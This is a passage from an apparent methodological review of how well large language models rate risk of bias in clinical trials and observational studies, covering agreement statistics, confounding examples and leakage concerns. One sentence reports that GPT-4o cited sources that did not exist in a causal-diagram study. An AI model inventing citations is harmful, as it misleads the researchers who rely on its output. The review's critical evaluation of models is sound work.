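Most later teams took their reference standard from published reviews. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues drew 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, took one trial from each of 75 Cochrane reviews. They gave the model only the methods section because they had written their protocol when ChatGPT could not process a whole paper. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, used 84 trials, but 60 of them came from a single review of exercise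 for Parkinson's disease. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, used 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews.

Two teams ran several models on the same trials, which makes the models easier to compare. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and reported their results in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. Nagao and Kawakita reported theirs in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*.

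Three more teams collected new human ratings of the trials. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with both new and published ratings. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 2, a small open model, on thousands of published ratings and tested it on trials from 2025.

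| Test | Model | Trials and tool | Human ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41% overall, weighted kappa 0.22 |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | 84, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 60% overall, weighted kappa 0.51 |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75, original tool | Cochrane reviews | 51% overall, kappa 0.22 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews; fresh panel | 65% of domain ratings; 74% |
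| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | 100, original tool; 100, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews; reviews in leading journals | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39; 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT-o3 | 50, RoB 2 | Published reviews; fresh panel | 36% overall; 46% |
| Nagao and Kawakita | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 | 180, RoB 2 | Reviews in an obstetrics journal | 43%, 45% and 60–62% overall |
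| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | 29, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 79% and 86% overall on two runs, with "some concerns" and "high" merged |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 24, original tool | Fresh panel | 73–74% of domain ratings |

Taneri's kappa of 0.51 is the highest for RoB 2 in the table but deserves little weight. One person ran every assessment, and the result mostly reflects how well ChatGPT matched a single review team. The paper also reports the model's sensitivity to high risk as 53%, but its counts give 78%, since ChatGPT agreed on 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane's reviewers rated high risk. The 53% is the proportion of ChatGPT's 40 high-risk ratings that the reviewers agreed with.

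### How a second human team compares

Gandhi and colleagues came closest to the fairest design, in which a second human team rates the same studies. They randomly chose one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses so that no single review team could dominate the results. Three of the researchers rated the trials without seeing the published ratings and resolved their disagreements. ChatGPT-o3 rated the same trials separately.

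The published ratings matched the panel's on 54% of trials and the model's matched on 46%, a difference of four trials. By this measure, ChatGPT-o3 did nearly as well as a second team. It did worse at picking out high-risk trials. The panel rated 11 trials high risk, and both the published reviews and the model flagged five of them. But the reviews flagged only one trial that the panel had not rated high risk, while the model flagged twelve. A reviewer who used the model to find the weakest trials would have had to check 17, of which the panel rated only five high risk.

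Huang and colleagues also had two sets of human ratings, Cochrane's and those of their own three reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers matched Cochrane on 65% of domain ratings and the reviewers on 74%. The reviewers matched Cochrane on about 82% on average. Part of the nine-point difference in the model's scores probably comes from the prompt, which the team had tuned to its reviewers' ratings on six other trials. The reviewers also used only the main text of each paper, as the model had to.

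In other studies, human raters agreed far less. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report that four raters in the 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.16 on the overall RoB 2 rating of 70 trials. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, adds that kappa for single domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. In a follow-up study, Minozzi's team wrote instructions for one medical topic, and kappa rose from −0.15 to 0.42. Shared rules helped people, as they seem to have helped the models tested by Lai and colleagues.

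Different Cochrane reviews also often disagree about the same trial. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, found 78 trials that had appeared in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure. The reviews all used the original tool, and they agreed on the overall rating for 56% of the trials but on allocation concealment for only 24%. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 1,604 trials, in which agreement ranged from 57% to 81% depending on the domain. Agreement on random sequence generation was 81% in that comparison and 24% in the one on blood pressure, so no single figure describes how well people use the tool.

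A simpler instrument may help people more than it helps models. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested ROBUST-RCT, a newer six-item tool designed for less experienced reviewers. Three medical students reached a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their ratings, well above the 0.16 for experienced raters using RoB 2. Four models agreed with the students' consensus at weighted AC2 values of 0.46 to 0.69. However, the study covered only nine trials, and AC2 can't be compared with kappa.

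### A high kappa can hide missed trials

Nyrhi and colleagues found much lower agreement on RoB 2 than on the original tool, but the gap probably overstates the difference between the tools. The RoB 2 figure covers only the overall rating, while the figure for the original tool pools ratings from seven domains. The trials also came from different reviews. They report that human raters typically reach a kappa of 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, so the best model's 0.13 is close to ordinary human performance.

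The published sensitivity and specificity figures for RoB 2 fit a sample in which the human reviewers had rated 20 of the 100 trials high risk:

| Model | High-risk trials flagged, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 11 | 18 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 10 | 16 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |

Gemini had the highest kappa but missed 19 of the 20 high-risk trials, the ones a reviewer would most want to find. ChatGPT o3 had the lowest kappa and found the most high-risk trials. Gemini's lead in kappa is too small to mean much, but a team choosing a model by kappa would still have picked the one that found the fewest high-risk trials.

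### Do newer models agree better?

Nagao and Kawakita provide the best evidence that newer models do better, because all three of their models rated the same 180 trials with the same prompt. ChatGPT-5 matched the published overall rating 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 45% for ChatGPT-4o and 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its kappa of 0.36 to 0.40 was higher than the 0.16 that Minozzi's raters reached on other trials. ChatGPT-5 is the newest general-purpose model in any of these tests, and later ones may do better.

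Other comparisons show less improvement. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues reran their test with Claude 3 Opus, and agreement on the overall rating was 45%, compared with 42% for Claude 2 with the same prompt. Nyrhi and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3 did as well as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, although they had expected the reasoning models to do better. Extra training on the task had a clearer effect. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model matched the reference standard on 73% to 74% of domain ratings, compared with 52% to 60% for the same model without that training. However, their result leaves out selective reporting, and clinicians selected the passages for the model.

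Newer models have improved least at judging selective reporting. All three of Nagao and Kawakita's models agreed with the published ratings on this domain for only 47% to 51% of trials. Judging it requires comparing the paper with the researchers' plan, which is usually in a trial registry or protocol. Nyrhi and colleagues found that their models failed to retrieve public protocols, even when told to and after identifying the right registration number. Without the plan, a model can't make the comparison, however well it reasons about the paper.

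### Lenient or conservative?

The direction of the errors varies from test to test. Some teams published enough counts to work it out, and to score a program that gives every trial or domain the most common human rating:

| Comparison | Model's agreement | Always the most common rating | Lenient errors | Conservative errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 71% ("high") | 30 | 7 |
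| Taneri, ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 62% ("some concerns") | 14 | 20 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT-o3 and fresh panel | 46% | 48% ("some concerns") | 9 | 18 |
| Gandhi and colleagues, ChatGPT-o3 and published ratings | 36% | 56% ("low") | 6 | 26 |
| Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high, domain ratings over two runs | 74% | 79% ("low") | 26 | 48 |

In every row, the program that reads nothing agrees with the humans more often than the model does, but the model has a higher kappa than the program, whose kappa is 0.

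ChatGPT-4o was mostly lenient in one test and somewhat conservative in another, so a model's errors don't always lean the same way. The direction depends partly on the mix of trials, because a model can't make a conservative error on a trial that humans rated high risk, and 53 of the 75 trials in Rose's sample had that rating. It also depends on which human ratings the model is compared with. ChatGPT-o3 made four conservative errors for every lenient one when judged against the published ratings, but only two when judged against the fresh panel, which was stricter than the published reviews.

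The prompt probably matters most when a paper leaves something out. Gandhi and colleagues told ChatGPT-o3 to judge only what the paper reported, and they think this made it mark trials down for gaps that their human panel could fill from registries. In the test by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, Claude 2 was lenient about missing information. It often assumed that staff had concealed the allocation, where the Cochrane reviewers objected that the paper gave no such information. Claude and the reviewers gave opposite ratings, "low" and "high", in 18 domain judgements, and Claude chose "low" in 16 of them. When the researchers reread the trials, they agreed with the Cochrane reviewers on six of the 18, chose "some concerns" for the other 12, and never agreed with Claude.

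A strict model can also miss serious problems. ChatGPT-o3 rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with the panel's 22%, but still missed six of the 11 trials the panel rated high risk. Review teams therefore can't assume that the trials a strict model passes are safe to leave unchecked.

### What carries over to observational studies

Finding the relevant facts in a paper is the skill most likely to carry over to observational studies, because models usually manage it even when they rate a trial wrongly. Lai, Lin and Liu traced 55 of their model's 74 disagreements with Cochrane's reviewers to judgement, and only 19 to different information from the paper. In the 2024 test by Lai and colleagues, the models gave the right reason for 89 of their 155 wrong answers. Several times a model wrote that the paper didn't explain how researchers had generated the random sequence, then rated the item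 low risk anyway, against the prompt's instructions. Yao and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern between human teams, whose reviews disagreed mainly because they had extracted different information from the same trial. A model that collects the relevant passages for a human reviewer could therefore be useful even if its ratings are not.

Results on items that depend on explicit statements should carry over to observational studies too. In the test by Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o agreed with Cochrane's reviewers on randomisation in 79% of trials, compared with 51% for the overall rating. The good results on the STROBE reporting checklist for observational studies also support this.

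Models are about as consistent on trials as on observational studies. ChatGPT-4o repeated its overall rating on 75% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer on two runs 85% of the time. On observational studies rated with ROBINS-I, three newer models repeated 71% to 100% of their domain ratings. The trial results also confirm that a model's consistency is a poor guide to its agreement with human reviewers. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran Claude 2 three times on each trial, and it agreed with Cochrane's reviewers about as often on the 68 trials where its rating stayed the same as on the 32 where it changed.

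Models can also apply the rule that turns domain ratings into an overall rating. Only two of Claude 2's 100 overall ratings clearly broke this rule, so nearly all the errors came from the domain ratings. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests this step alone by giving a model the five domain ratings and asking for the overall one. For observational studies, an ordinary program could do this step just as well.

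The scores themselves do not carry over to a different tool and mix of studies, even for domains that the tools share. On trials, deviations from intended interventions was among the hardest domains for both people and models, with a kappa of 0.04 between Minozzi's raters and 0.03 between ChatGPT-o3 and Gandhi's panel. Yet it was Gemini's best domain on ROBINS-I, with 79.6% agreement. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report that GPT-4's kappa on ROBINS-I was 0.13, about the same as on RoB 2, although it matched the human overall rating on 61% of the observational studies.

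The trial results don't show whether language models can judge confounding, because RoB 2 has no question about it. Even larger datasets of the same kind would not help. For example, *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 521 reports of trials in children, with answers to 8,954 signalling questions, but none of these questions requires a reviewer to decide what the researchers should have adjusted for.

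Assessing a trial or an observational study involves noticing what the paper leaves out. The likely gaps in a trial report are the same every time, such as how staff concealed the allocation or whether a protocol exists, and the tool includes prompts to check for them. But in the velotrine cohort, the missing factor was kidney function, which appears in neither the paper nor the ROBINS-I form.

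## Why is confounding the hardest judgment?

To judge confounding, a reviewer has to know what else could explain a study's result and decide whether the researchers dealt with it well enough. Much of that knowledge comes from outside the paper, while in most other domains reviewers can rely more on what the researchers wrote about records, follow-up and outcomes. Confounding also tends to decide the overall rating, because reviewers using ROBINS-I usually rate it at least as severely as any other domain.

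These are reasons to expect models to do worst on confounding, but the test results only partly support that. In several tests, models did worse on another judgment.

### How large the distortion can be

Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Frailty triples the risk of death, and 60% of the people who take the drug are frail, compared with 20% of those who don't. Setting the risk for a person who isn't frail at 1, frailty adds 2, so the drug appears to have this effect:

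risk ratio = (1 + 0.6 × 2) / (1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2.2 / 1.4 = 1.57

A drug that has no effect on the risk of death can appear harmful if doctors prescribe it more often to frail patients. If 60% of users and 20% of non-users are frail, and 15% of frail people and 5% of others die during the study, there will be 110 deaths among 1,000 users and 70 among 1,000 non-users. The drug would appear to raise the risk of death by 57%. If doctors instead favored robust patients, so that 20% of users and 60% of non-users were frail, the same drug would appear to cut the risk by 36%.

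*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) uses the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had already had a heart attack, as a test case for confounding. Taking a placebo should have made almost no difference to survival, yet death rates in the placebo group differed by 13.1 percentage points between men who took their pills as instructed and men who did not. In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted for a list of patient characteristics, which reduced the gap only to 9.4 points. Decades later, other researchers chose the confounders more carefully, used better methods and reduced it to 2.5. A reviewer who trusted the 1980 analysis because it adjusted for patient characteristics would have accepted a result that was mostly bias.

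### What a sound judgement takes

The reviewer has to start with the right confounders for the question, and the paper may not name them all.

The researchers must also have measured each confounder well. Suppose their data include a diagnosis code for frailty, which doctors entered for half of the frail patients and for nobody else. Adjusting for the code removes the confounding by frailty among patients who have it, since all of them are frail. But the patients without it include 300 frail people among 700 users and 100 among 900 non-users, so in this group the drug still appears to raise the risk of death by 52%. Combining the two groups with the Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard weighted average, gives a risk ratio of 1.35. The researchers could truthfully write that they had adjusted for frailty, even though more than half of the false increase would remain. To suspect this problem,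 a reviewer needs to know how doctors use the code.

The statistical method also has to control for confounding adequately. If researchers sort patients into "under 65" and "65 and over", large age differences remain within each band. This part of the judgement is the easiest to make from the text, because the methods section usually describes the statistical method.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create bias. Epidemiologists decide which variables to adjust for using a causal diagram, also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes the diagram as a picture of the process that generated the data. In the frailty example, one arrow runs from frailty to drug use and another from frailty to death. Frailty therefore makes drug use and death associated even though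 the drug has no effect, and adjusting for frailty removes that association.

Now suppose a pill does prevent strokes, by lowering blood pressure. 1,000 people take it and 1,000 similar people don't. After a year, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have high blood pressure. If 10% of people with high blood pressure and 2% of the others have a stroke, there are 36 strokes with the pill and 68 without it, a reduction of 47%. A researcher who adjusts for blood pressure at one year compares people with equal blood pressure and finds no effect. Blood pressure is a mediator, a step between the treatment and the outcome, and adjusting for it removes the benefit that the study set out to measure.

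A collider is a variable with two or more arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, adjusting for one can create an association where no causal link exists. Suppose a drug has no connection with a disease that affects 100 of 1,000 users and 100 of 1,000 non-users. Everyone with the disease goes into hospital, and so do 20% of users because of a side effect. Among people in hospital, 100 of 280 users have the disease, compared with all 100 non-users. In a study restricted to hospital patients, the drug would appear to protect against the disease.

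A reviewer can't tell from the list of adjustment variables alone whether researchers have made either mistake. Cholesterol measured before a patient starts a statin is a confounder, because doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol. But cholesterol measured a year later is a mediator, because statins lower it. The paper's table may use the word "cholesterol" in either case, so the reviewer has to find out when it was measured and know what the drug does.

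Finally, the reviewer has to judge what the remaining confounding could do to the result. Researchers often report an E-value, which is the weakest association an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away entirely:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, or 1 divided by the risk ratio when that is below 1. For the 1.57 in the frailty example, the E-value is 2.52. Frailty is three times as common among users and triples the risk of death, so it is strong enough to account for that ratio. For velotrine's adjusted risk ratio of 0.70, the E-value is 2.21. Weak kidneys are three times as common in the older-pill group and raise the risk of heart failure sixfold, so they are also strong enough. A computer can easily calculate an E-value, but someone still has to think of factors like frailty or weak kidneys, because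 the calculation doesn't show whether such a factor exists.

### Whether researchers adjusted, and whether it was enough

The tools differ in how much of this judgment they require. Reviewers using the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale award comparability stars for the factors the researchers adjusted for, regardless of which ones they left out, so the frailty study could earn both stars by adjusting for age and sex.

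On ROBINS-I, reviewers decide whether the researchers controlled for all the important confounders, whether they measured them validly and reliably, and whether they adjusted for anything that the treatment could have affected. A study that earns stars for comparability on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale could still get a serious rating on ROBINS-I. A model can award the stars by finding a sentence in the methods section, but no sentence in the paper contains the ROBINS-I answers. Gandhi and colleagues similarly suggest that models perform well on checklists with explicit criteria and have more trouble with domain-based tools.

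### What the scores show

If this explanation is right, models should do well on checklist items about adjustment, badly on the confounding domain of ROBINS-I, and worse on confounding than on other domains.

| Test | Result on confounding | Weakest result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale | 92%, 82% and 77% correct for three models | Similarity of other treatments, 67–70% |
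| Dubey and colleagues, Newcastle-Ottawa Scale | Probably at least 71% agreement | Length of follow-up, 61% |
| Adam and colleagues, Navigation Guide | About 89% near matches | Selection bias, 76% near matches |
| Hasan and colleagues, ROBINS-I | Not among the best domains | Not singled out |
| Wang and colleagues, ROBINS-I | Between 14% and 69% for Claude | GPT on selection of participants, 14% |

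Two of the three models' scores on Xia's adjustment item, though high, are close to what a program would get by always answering "low risk". ChatGPT-4o was right on 55 of 60 ratings, and its F1 score of 0.81 implies that it correctly flagged 11 high-risk ratings. Its other five ratings were wrong, so the experts must have rated between 12 and 16 as high risk, and the program would have scored 73% to 80%. Moonshot scored 77% and DeepSeek-V3 82%. Only ChatGPT-4o was clearly better, and it caught at least two-thirds of the high-risk ratings. The experts had seen the models' answers before settling their own, which may have raised all three scores.

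Dubey and colleagues report that a specialist who checked the disagreements found them concentrated in outcome assessment and comparability, which the team calls subjective domains. But their figures don't show the most disagreements on comparability. The tool and the expert disagreed on length of follow-up in 12 of the 31 studies and on completeness of follow-up in nine. If these two items had the most disagreements, as the abstract implies, comparability accounts for at most nine of the 48.

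In the test by Adam and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and the reviewers were on opposite sides of the scale in 14 of roughly 126 confounding ratings. This gives the 89% agreement in the table, a little below the model's 92% average. But the prompt included the reviewers' passages and PFAS instructions, so it supplied much of the knowledge needed for this hard judgment.

ROBINS-I should be the best test of how well models judge confounding, but neither Mayo Clinic team reports a figure for confounding in its headline results. GPT-4 did best in other domains. Claude's agreement with the human reviewers was below 69% in every domain, so its agreement on confounding was mediocre at best.

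Models score higher on a checklist's adjustment item than on ROBINS-I domains, as the explanation predicts. The prediction that confounding will be their worst domain has no direct support, and selection has the lowest published score in two tests. Those selection scores may contradict the explanation less than they seem to, because deciding whether a study left out people for reasons connected with both treatment and outcome also requires knowing how patients came to be in it.

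### Can models name the confounders?

A model with enough medical knowledge could identify confounders that a paper doesn't mention. Huntington-Klein and Murray tested this with the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each of 172 variables as a confounder or not. The reference standard drew on expert judgments from the original researchers in 1980, a reanalysis in 2016 and a panel in 2024 that added some variables and removed others.

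The models labelled most of the variables on the 1980 list as confounders. Only GPT-4o did so for at least half of the variables added in 2016. The models were more likely to apply the label to variables that the 2024 panel had considered and removed than to those it had added. The answers also changed with the model, the wording of the prompt and the order of the multiple-choice options.

When the researchers asked separately whether each variable affected pill-taking and whether it affected death, the models labelled 82% to 94% of all variables as confounders, including most of those the experts had rejected. A reviewer relying on such a model would find an omitted confounder in every study and so would rate every study the same. The prompt referred only to "a certain medication X", so the models had less context than a reviewer who has the paper. But their training data almost certainly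 included discussion of this famous trial, which has received far more attention than most trials and cohorts. All three models are now two years old.

Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, had GPT-4o and o1 draw 15 causal diagrams for a study of statins and heart disease. They counted how many of seven standard risk factors each diagram included: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Seven of the 15 diagrams had six factors, and none had race. All three of o1's diagrams left out cholesterol, one of the main reasons doctors prescribe statins. One of GPT-4o's diagrams had an arrow in each direction between statins and cholesterol, so it couldn't be used to decide what to adjust for. In one run, four of the ten sources GPT-4o cited did not exist.

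Models would probably do worse on a new drug, because statins and heart disease are among the most studied subjects in medicine. But the test may also have underrated them. Its seven factors come from a score for predicting heart disease, and a predictor is a confounder only if it also influences who gets the drug. The models often proposed sensible variables outside the score, such as diet, exercise and income, but got no credit for them.

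The most encouraging finding comes from Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. They tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11 results from four published observational studies. For each result, they gave the models the exposure, outcome, measured confounders and effect size, and asked them to calculate the E-value, judge whether unmeasured confounding could explain the result, and name three possible unmeasured confounders.

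ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated every E-value correctly without being shown the formula. Xiang and colleagues considered all the suggested confounders plausible, but had no expert list to score them against. Naming a plausible confounder is easier than naming the most important one. For velotrine, a model could have suggested diet, income and exercise, all plausible, and still have missed kidney function, the most important one.

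The models' judgements mostly followed effect size. They answered "unlikely" or "possibly" for large effects and "possibly" or "highly likely" for tiny ones. This is somewhat reasonable, but a model can do it by reading one number in the prompt. A small effect from a well-controlled study may deserve more trust than a large one from a study that missed the main confounder.

### Can models spot a flawed design?

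*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests a related skill, choosing a sound research design, with 174 questions drawn mainly from published research. For each question, the model had to name a general strategy and then give a full specification, including the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the details of the design. It named the right strategy in 81% of cases and got the full specification right in 38%. We can't tell from the 38% how often the control variables were wrong, because a mistake in any element makes the whole specification count as wrong. A model that independently got each of five elements right 82% of the time would get all five right only 37% of the time.

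In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones in a simulation and ran small experiments to find out why some were lost. In one scenario, a hidden mission zone affects both how high the drones fly and how much electromagnetic interference they meet, so altitude seems to cause failures that are actually caused by the interference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with a best possible 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the model's written explanation, and giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

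This is some evidence about whether models look for hidden causes without prompting. It is weaker evidence about how they apply risk-of-bias tools, because the form directs the rater to confounding. Stronger models have also come out since.

The test closest to appraising papers comes from economics. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around GPT-4o that checks studies comparing places before and after a policy with places that didn't adopt it. It checks eleven things, including confounding from another policy introduced at the same time. The researchers wrote a short artificial study with good evidence on all eleven, then added one flaw at a time. The system caught eight of the eleven flaws, while a keyword search caught two.

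The researchers introduced some of the flaws by rewriting passages to describe a faulty analysis in ordinary language, and the system caught all of these. They introduced the others by deleting the section that contained the evidence, and the system missed three of these. The deletions are the closer match to velotrine, but even for these the model had a list of what to look for.

Immortal time, a period of follow-up when the outcome can't happen by design, should be easier for models to spot than an omitted confounder. In *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) illustrate it by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Someone who wins at 70 can't have died at 50, so counting a winner's years from birth makes the prize look protective. A reader can detect this bias from how the groups are defined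 and when follow-up starts, without knowing any medicine.

Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, call immortal time and prevalent-user bias common and important in observational studies of treatments. The velotrine team would have caused prevalent-user bias by comparing everyone already taking the pills. Tests of whether models notice these flaws in published papers are hard to find, though they would be easy to run because researchers have already identified many papers that contain them.

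### Errors that tests have shown, and errors that people suspect

Some models default to one answer. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek answered "possibly" for all 11 results, whether the E-value was 1.32 or 4.25. Its answer matched ChatGPT's seven times, so a reviewer who checked only whether the two agreed might have thought DeepSeek was doing a fair job. Labelling nearly every variable a confounder has the same effect, because the answer no longer depends on the study.

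Models can also decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues designed their system to return "unknown" when it found no relevant passage, and it did so for about 40% of its checks on 26 real economics papers. Abstaining is better than inventing an answer, but when a paper never mentions a confounder, the omission is itself evidence that the study didn't adjust for it. A model that answers "no information" because the velotrine paper never mentions kidneys has failed to conclude that the study didn't adjust for kidney function.

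When the same system did give ratings, it was usually too severe. Two people rated five of the papers and reconciled their answers, and the system rated the risk higher than they did on 25 of 33 checks.

Models also seem likely to give credit for any adjustment, however poor, but nobody has shown this. They have answered "yes" too readily on checklists for qualitative research, though one result on adjustment suggests the opposite. Moonshot made 14 errors on Xia's adjustment item, and the published figures imply that in at least eight of them it marked down studies that the experts had accepted. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of a paper, one adjusted for the main confounder and one only for trivial variables, and comparing the ratings.

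Models may also repeat the researchers' own account of their limitations. A model might rate the velotrine study serious if the discussion section admits that kidney function was missing, and moderate if it doesn't, which would reward researchers for omitting limitations. The economics test is slightly reassuring, because GPT-4o still caught flaws after the researchers had reworded them to remove giveaway phrases. But the text still described the faulty analysis, and a paper with a missing confounder may contain no such description. Deleting the limitations paragraph from a set of papers and rerunning the ratings would show how much models depend on it.

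### People disagree about confounding too

A model's errors on confounding are hard to count because human reviewers often disagree about it. Saadi and colleagues compared published reviews and found that two reviews of the same study gave the same confounding rating 60.5% of the time. By the rough method used earlier for overall ratings, each review would be right about 77% of the time, so a model that made no mistakes would match a single review only about 77% of the time. Reviewers in controlled tests also agreed poorly on confounding, whether they used ROBINS-I or the simpler Newcastle-Ottawa question.

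Experts also revise their views about which confounders matter. The lists for the Coronary Drug Project changed between 1980 and 2016 and again in 2024, and a model that matched the 1980 list perfectly would have left most of the bias in place. The reviewers' consensus on PFAS studies was also open to argument. When a PFAS specialist rechecked GPT-5-mini's disagreements with the reviewers, the specialist's ratings fell on the model's side of the scale in most of the confounding cases.

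Disagreement between reviewers is easier to resolve than a model's error if the reviewers list the confounders they considered. If one reviewer rates a velotrine study at moderate risk of confounding and another rates it at serious risk, they can compare lists, find that only one includes kidney function, and ask a diabetes specialist whether it belongs. Published reviews often leave out the list, so a researcher who scores a model against their ratings can't tell whether the model or the reviewers missed a confounder.

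## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

The scores in the published comparisons are less certain than they look, and they could overstate or understate how well models do this task. Few teams report basic safeguards against inflating a model's score, and some models' training data may have included the human ratings. But some of the errors attributed to models are the reviewers' mistakes, and most of the tested models are at least a generation old.

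### Safeguards that teams seldom report

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 studies, containing 440 tests of models on systematic review tasks such as screening papers, extracting data and judging quality. The average score for completeness of reporting was 0.52 out of 1. It was 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol.

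The worst gap concerned locking the test set, which means settling the prompt before seeing how the model does on the papers used for scoring. Teams reported doing this in only one of the 440 tests. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 30 studies, and each prompt would match the reviewers 60% of the time in the long run. If the prompts make independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average by luck. With 300 studies, it would score about 64%. Real prompts share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still inflate the model's score.

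Huang and colleagues tuned their prompt on six trials outside their sample, and other teams may have taken the same precaution without reporting it. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) studied where models and people disagreed on 38 papers about post-traumatic stress. They reworded the checklist to remove the ambiguities, then applied the new version to the same 38 papers and to papers from two other fields. A gain on the 38 papers could partly reflect rewording that suited those papers, so the other fields give a fairer test.

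Without a protocol, a team can choose its agreement measure after seeing the results, and the same ratings can look poor on kappa and good on AC1. A team could also merge two ratings into one, count near misses as matches, or drop a domain on which the model did badly. Reviewers would call this selective reporting in a drug study. Nyrhi et al. and Adam et al. both registered their plans in advance, which makes their weak results easier to trust.

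Missing model details prevent anyone from checking a score, though they don't raise it directly. Sahu cites research in which the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within a few months, sometimes for the worse. A reader who knows only that a team used "ChatGPT" can't tell which model produced the ratings.

Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues still rated the risk of bias as low in 60.6% of their assessments of these studies. That is only partly reassuring, because readers can't detect unreported leakage. The study teams claimed that a model beat some comparator in 64.8% of the tests and was ready for practical use in 47.5%, though nearly always with qualifications.

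### Ratings the model may already have read

Leakage can also happen before a team writes its first prompt. Cochrane publishes its reviewers' ratings of each trial, often with reasons, and many journals publish similar tables. A model trained on these pages might repeat a rating it has read without judging the paper. If it remembers the ratings for a share *s* of the studies and agrees with the reviewers on a share *a* of the rest, then:

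score = s + (1 − s) × a

If a model matches the published ratings for 40% of the studies in a comparison, but had memorized the ratings for 10% of all the studies, its agreement on the rest is only 33%.

Most tests on published ratings could have this problem, including the Mayo Clinic's tests on ROBINS-I. Using recent reviews only partly helps. Nyrhi and colleagues used Cochrane reviews published in 2024 and 2025, but an older review may have rated the same trials.

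Two results suggest that memorisation had little effect, at least for trials. A model that had memorised Cochrane's ratings should match them better than it matches new ratings of the same trials. In Huang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Cochrane's overall rating on 57.5% of trials and the new reviewers' on 65%, for the effect of being assigned to a treatment. For the effect of keeping to a treatment, it matched both on 70%. ChatGPT-o3 also matched Gandhi's new panel better than the published ratings. Neither comparison is decisive, since Huang's team had tuned its prompt to its own reviewers. But leakage raises scores, so it is unlikely to explain low ones.

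The reviewers in the PFAS test made new ratings for the project, so those ratings can't have been in the training data, although the 2022 report on the same studies could have been. Adam and colleagues report that Gemini 3 returns an error when it detects that it is repeating training text, and that it never returned one. This is only weak reassurance, because a model can learn a rating without repeating any text word for word. GPT-5-mini gives no such warning, but its results were similar.

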